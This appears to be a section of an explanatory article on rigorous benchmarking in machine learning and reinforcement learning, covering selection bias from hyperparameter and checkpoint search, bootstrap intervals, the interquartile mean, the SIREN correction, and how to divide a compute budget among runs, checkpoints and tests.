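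Suppose a team tries ten settings with three runs each. The settings' true averages have a standard deviation of 2 points, and single runs of each setting have a standard deviation of 3 points around its average. On average, the winning setting will look about 4.1 points better than the average one, but only 2.3 points of that lead are real. The second stage removes the other 1.7 or so, giving an unbiased estimate for the chosen setting. That setting is still about 0.8 points worse on average than the best one, because the first stage sometimes picks the wrong one.

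Patterson and colleagues raise two objections to the two-stage procedure. The first-stage runs can take up most of the computation, yet they contribute nothing to the reported score. The second stage can also produce a very tight interval around the chosen setting's score, which readers may mistake for an equally precise estimate of the best the method can do. The interval doesn't account for the chance that another search would have picked a different setting.

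The importance of the second objection depends on what a paper claims. If it recommends one particular setting, two-stage tuning estimates the right quantity. If it claims that the method reaches a certain score after tuning, the team would have to repeat the whole search many times. A hundred repeats of the search in the example would take 3,000 runs. Patterson and colleagues' alternative needs fewer new runs because it resamples the existing ones, but it keeps the selection bias, as explained earlier. They still consider two-stage tuning much better than tuning by hand or reporting the first stage's results directly.

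### Give every method the same search

A simulation by Zhang and colleagues shows that a system can appear better than an equally accurate one because its developers tried more versions. Both systems have a true accuracy of about 60 per cent. Each system's developers test several equally good versions on 500 questions and report the best of those scores. When both try three versions, the first system has the higher reported score 48 per cent of the time. When the first system's developers try 50 versions and the other's still try three, this rises to 94 per cent.

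Equal search budgets would remove the advantage of searching more, and disclosing the budget takes no extra computation. But equal budgets would not remove the designer's curse or the larger bias of noisier methods. Patterson and colleagues suggest that researchers who can't run a fully fair comparison handicap their own method, for example by giving it a smaller network. If it still wins, the result is a cautious estimate of its advantage.

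### Summarise many runs on many tasks

Agarwal and colleagues, who ran the Atari experiment with 100 runs per game, recommended several tools for summarising scores across tasks. Take two invented methods with four runs on each of three tasks, with scores rescaled so that the tasks are comparable:

| Task | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 24, 26, 30 | 22, 27, 28, 31 |
| 2 | 41, 44, 50, 53 | 38, 40, 43, 47 |
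| 3 | 5, 62, 70, 75 | 55, 58, 60, 63 |

A's *interquartile mean* is the average of the six scores that remain after dropping the lowest three (5, 20 and 24) and the highest three (62, 70 and 75) from all twelve. It is 40.7 for A and 42.3 for B. A's failed run on task 3 still counts as a low score, but the result would be the same if that run had scored 0 or 20.

A *stratified bootstrap interval* expresses the uncertainty from having few runs. The computer draws four scores at random from each task's four, with replacement, so that every task keeps its share of the data. One such resample for A might be:

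- task 1: 20, 24, 24, 30
- task 2: 41, 41, 50, 53
- task 3: 5, 5, 62, 75

After dropping the three lowest and three highest scores, the remaining six are 24, 24, 30, 41, 41 and 50, which average 35.0. The computer repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval.

A *performance profile* shows the share of runs that score above each threshold. All of B's runs score above 10, compared with 92 per cent of A's. But 25 per cent of A's runs score above 60, compared with 8 per cent of B's. The two curves cross, so neither method is better at every threshold.

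The *probability of improvement* is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of the other on the same task. B wins 11 of the 16 possible pairings on task 1, 3 on task 2 and 5 on task 3, which averages 40 per cent. A therefore wins more often, although B has the higher mean and interquartile mean. Every win counts equally, whatever its size, so the losses of A's failed run, each by at least 50 points, count no more than narrow ones.

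Patterson and colleagues warn against using the interquartile mean just to reduce the number of runs. Agarwal and colleagues designed the measure for collections of tasks, where a few very easy or nearly impossible games can dominate an average. On a single task it can hide failed runs, as it could in the reward-repair experiments.

Bootstrap intervals can also be wrong when failures are rare. On a simple navigation task, about 5 per cent of Patterson and colleagues' DQN runs scored very badly. A sample of ten runs has a 60 per cent chance of including no such failure, and resampling cannot produce a failure that is not in the data. In one sample of ten, four kinds of interval, including the bootstrap, missed the true mean. A more conservative interval contained it but was so wide that distinguishing DQN from an alternative could take 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap. About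 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals on this task.

Even without rare failures, the bootstrap underestimates uncertainty when there are few runs per task. With four runs, it makes the standard error of a mean about 13 per cent too small, and adding more tasks doesn't correct this.

None of these tools corrects scores that are already maxima. Suppose each score in the table is the best of 20 equally good checkpoints, measured with noise that has a standard deviation of 2 points. Each score is then 3.7 points too high on average, and the interquartile mean and both ends of its interval are too high by about the same amount. The interval doesn't widen to reflect this error, because taking the best of 20 scores cuts the standard deviation of the noise by about half.

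The probability of improvement can be badly wrong when it is calculated from best-checkpoint scores. In the earlier example, two equally good methods had noise levels of 2 and 6 points, and each reported its best of 20 checkpoints. The noisier method would win more than 99 per cent of pairings, when the correct figure is 50 per cent. Applying these tools to scores from a fixed checkpoint or a fresh test avoids this error.

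### Correct for the winner's curse

Zhang and colleagues also propose a correction, called SIREN, for reporting results after a search over prompts. It assumes that the team has finished searching and fixed a shortlist of candidates. It also needs a pool of questions that the search never used and that are independent samples of the tasks of interest. The procedure is:

1. Split the pool at random into two halves.
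2. Score every candidate on the first half and turn the scores into weights. A candidate with score x gets a weight proportional to exp(x/τ), so a smaller τ puts more of the weight on the best candidates.
3. Average the candidates' scores on the second half, using those weights.
4. Repeat with new random splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.
5. Work out how much each question contributed, both through the second-half scores and by shifting the weights, and randomly reweight the questions to get an interval.

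In simulations with 100 to 2,000 questions and up to ten candidates, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 93.9 to 95.9 per cent of the time. The mathematics requires the weights to change smoothly. When the top scorer received all the weight, coverage fell as low as 89.8 per cent for two candidates of slightly different quality, because a few questions could change which one scored higher and the interval did not account for that.

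With smooth weights, the result can be close to a plain average of the shortlist, which is a drawback because most teams would deploy only the winner. The main experiments used τ = 1 with scores between 0 and 1, so a candidate that scores 0.40 gets 52.5 per cent of the weight and one that scores 0.30 gets 47.5 per cent.

In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, the winner's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, but that value describes the smooth mixture. When they compared each approach with the quantity it was meant to estimate, the plain winner was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24. So most of the apparent bias came from the difference between deploying the winner and deploying a random mixture.

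A training run's checkpoints could serve as the shortlist, although the paper tested prompts and programs built around a model, not reinforcement learning checkpoints. The extra calculation takes milliseconds, but the team has to score every candidate on the whole pool. The interval would reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of questions, so a claim about a training method would still need several training runs.

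### Resample whole runs, and publish every answer

A confidence interval for a method's performance has to count each training run as one observation. In one task from Corazza and colleagues, a simulated patient makes a lasting recovery only after a hidden sequence of gene treatments. Plain Q-learning agents, which had no memory of earlier treatments, triggered that recovery in 42.2 per cent of 2,500 test episodes. Those episodes came from 50 training runs with 50 episodes each, so the interval should be based on 50 observations.

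The margin of error would be ±1.9 percentage points if all 2,500 episodes were independent, and ±13.7 if every run either always or never triggered the recovery. The actual runs fell between these extremes but varied a lot, and 16 of the 50 triggered it in at most 15 per cent of episodes. Corazza and colleagues therefore resampled whole runs rather than individual episodes.

Publishing each model's answer to every question lets readers account for correlation between two models' results, which they can't do from the average scores alone. If two models each score about 50 per cent on the same 500 problems, treating the scores as independent gives the difference a standard error of 3.2 points. If the models tend to get the same problems right, with a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 2.2 points. Published answers also let others apply a different grader or split the questions again.

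*Open RL Benchmark* (2024) makes a similar case for sharing run data, code and experimental details, since many researchers lack the resources to reproduce a baseline. Storing the data takes few resources by comparison. The invented RLVR team's 300 scores come from 150,000 answers, which take up about 600 megabytes at 4,000 characters each. But published answers reveal selection only if they include those from the checkpoints and runs that the team did not choose.

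### Is reliable benchmarking affordable?

In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) tested how often 95 per cent bootstrap intervals contain the true overall score. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times each on 14 small, classic tasks and treated the results as the truth. They then drew 1,000 simulated experiments at each of several sizes from those results and checked the intervals against the true score.

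Jordan and colleagues found that, when every task counted equally, confidence intervals became reliable only at between 50 and 100 runs per algorithm and task (the paper gives both figures). Even with 100 runs, the intervals averaged 0.15 in width on a scale that generally runs from 0 to 1. Many influential papers used one, three or five runs, so they estimate that reliable intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times more computing.

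They conclude that benchmark scores shouldn't be the only evidence for an idea, and recommend more controlled experiments on why an algorithm works. In their survey of reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, 91 per cent of the empirical papers measured performance and about 35 per cent included experiments on why an algorithm works.

The argument is convincing for rankings of many similar algorithms but weaker for a single comparison with a large effect. Jordan and colleagues themselves found that well-separated algorithms need fewer runs and that adding tasks reduces the uncertainty. They also count two algorithms as different only if their intervals don't overlap. Patterson and colleagues point out that this test easily misses real differences. When two averages are equally uncertain, the overlap test needs about twice as many runs as testing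 the difference directly.

Asking why an algorithm works also leaves run-to-run noise in place, but it helps because researchers can choose a small, fast environment where the effect should be large.

Faster simulators can make it practical to do many runs. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) notes that rigorous comparisons can take thousands of training hours, and offers a hardware-accelerated benchmark for agents that learn to reach specified goals. Faster simulators help little with language models, where 100 large training runs would be too expensive.

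### How to divide a fixed budget

A team with a limited budget can still divide it well. Suppose it trains S runs, averages the scores of C late checkpoints from each, and takes the whole test R times with each checkpoint. The variance of the method's average score is

V(run) / S + V(checkpoint) / (S × C) + V(evaluation) / (S × C × R).

This formula adds a term for checkpoints to the earlier one for runs and evaluations. Testing the same checkpoint again shrinks only the last term, while adding a checkpoint shrinks the last two. For a given number of tests, it is therefore better to test more checkpoints once each, as long as the run has enough late ones.

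Let m be the number of tests per run, each on a different checkpoint. The variance is then proportional to V(run) + (V(checkpoint) + V(evaluation))/m, and the cost per run is the cost of training plus m times the cost of a test. The best choice minimises the product of the two, which gives

m = √[(cost of a run / cost of a test) × (V(checkpoint) + V(evaluation)) / V(run)].

Suppose the standard deviation is 2 points between runs, 1 point between late checkpoints and 2 points between repeated tests. Suppose also that a training run uses as much of the budget as 100 tests, and that the whole budget would cover 1,000 tests. The formula then gives m ≈ 11, and the budget covers nine runs.

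| Runs | Late checkpoints per run | Tests per checkpoint | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 45 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 1 | 11 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 11 | 1 | 0.70 |

All four plans use practically the same budget. The first puts 90 per cent of it into testing and has almost three times the error of the last. Even with the best plan and an equal budget for the baseline, the team would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference were at least about 2.8 points.

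When training takes much more compute than testing, thorough testing adds little to the total. If a run takes as much compute as 10,000 tests, the formula gives 112 tests per run, which adds only about 1 per cent. Heavy training compute is therefore a reason to use few seeds, but not to accept a noisy evaluation.

The calculation assumes that late checkpoints fluctuate independently around a plateau and that the team averages them rather than picking the best one. It leaves out the error from the choice of test questions, which all the runs share, so only more questions can reduce it. The variances have to come from earlier runs of similar methods. The DQN agents of Corazza and colleagues fluctuated so much between late checkpoints that a team would need far more than 11 tests per run.

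### When one run is enough

Verma's single-seed exception covers quantities whose variation a team can bound from within one run. One example is the average number of drafted words accepted in EAGLE-3, a technique that speeds up text generation by having a small model draft several words for a large model to check. This average varied little between prompts, and changing the sampling temperature moved it by only 1.6 percentage points, so Verma put the uncertainty at about ±2 points without a second seed. Speed measurements also qualify if the team repeats them over many batches, but a claim that training is stable does not.

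Small variation within a training run is weak evidence for claims that depend on training, because a model can give consistent answers and still come from an unusually lucky run. Relying on small variation within a run works for EAGLE-3 because its claim is about the speed of one existing system.

Researchers can also apply a stricter rule to results they have already published, which takes little work if they kept the data. Verma did this with three earlier findings. A plateau in maths training held up. A loss of performance after full fine-tuning was better supported than Verma had first said. The third finding was that storing a model's weights in a compact 4-bit format did not reduce quality. It had rested on one seed and did not hold up with more, so Verma marked it as retracted and left the original claim visible.
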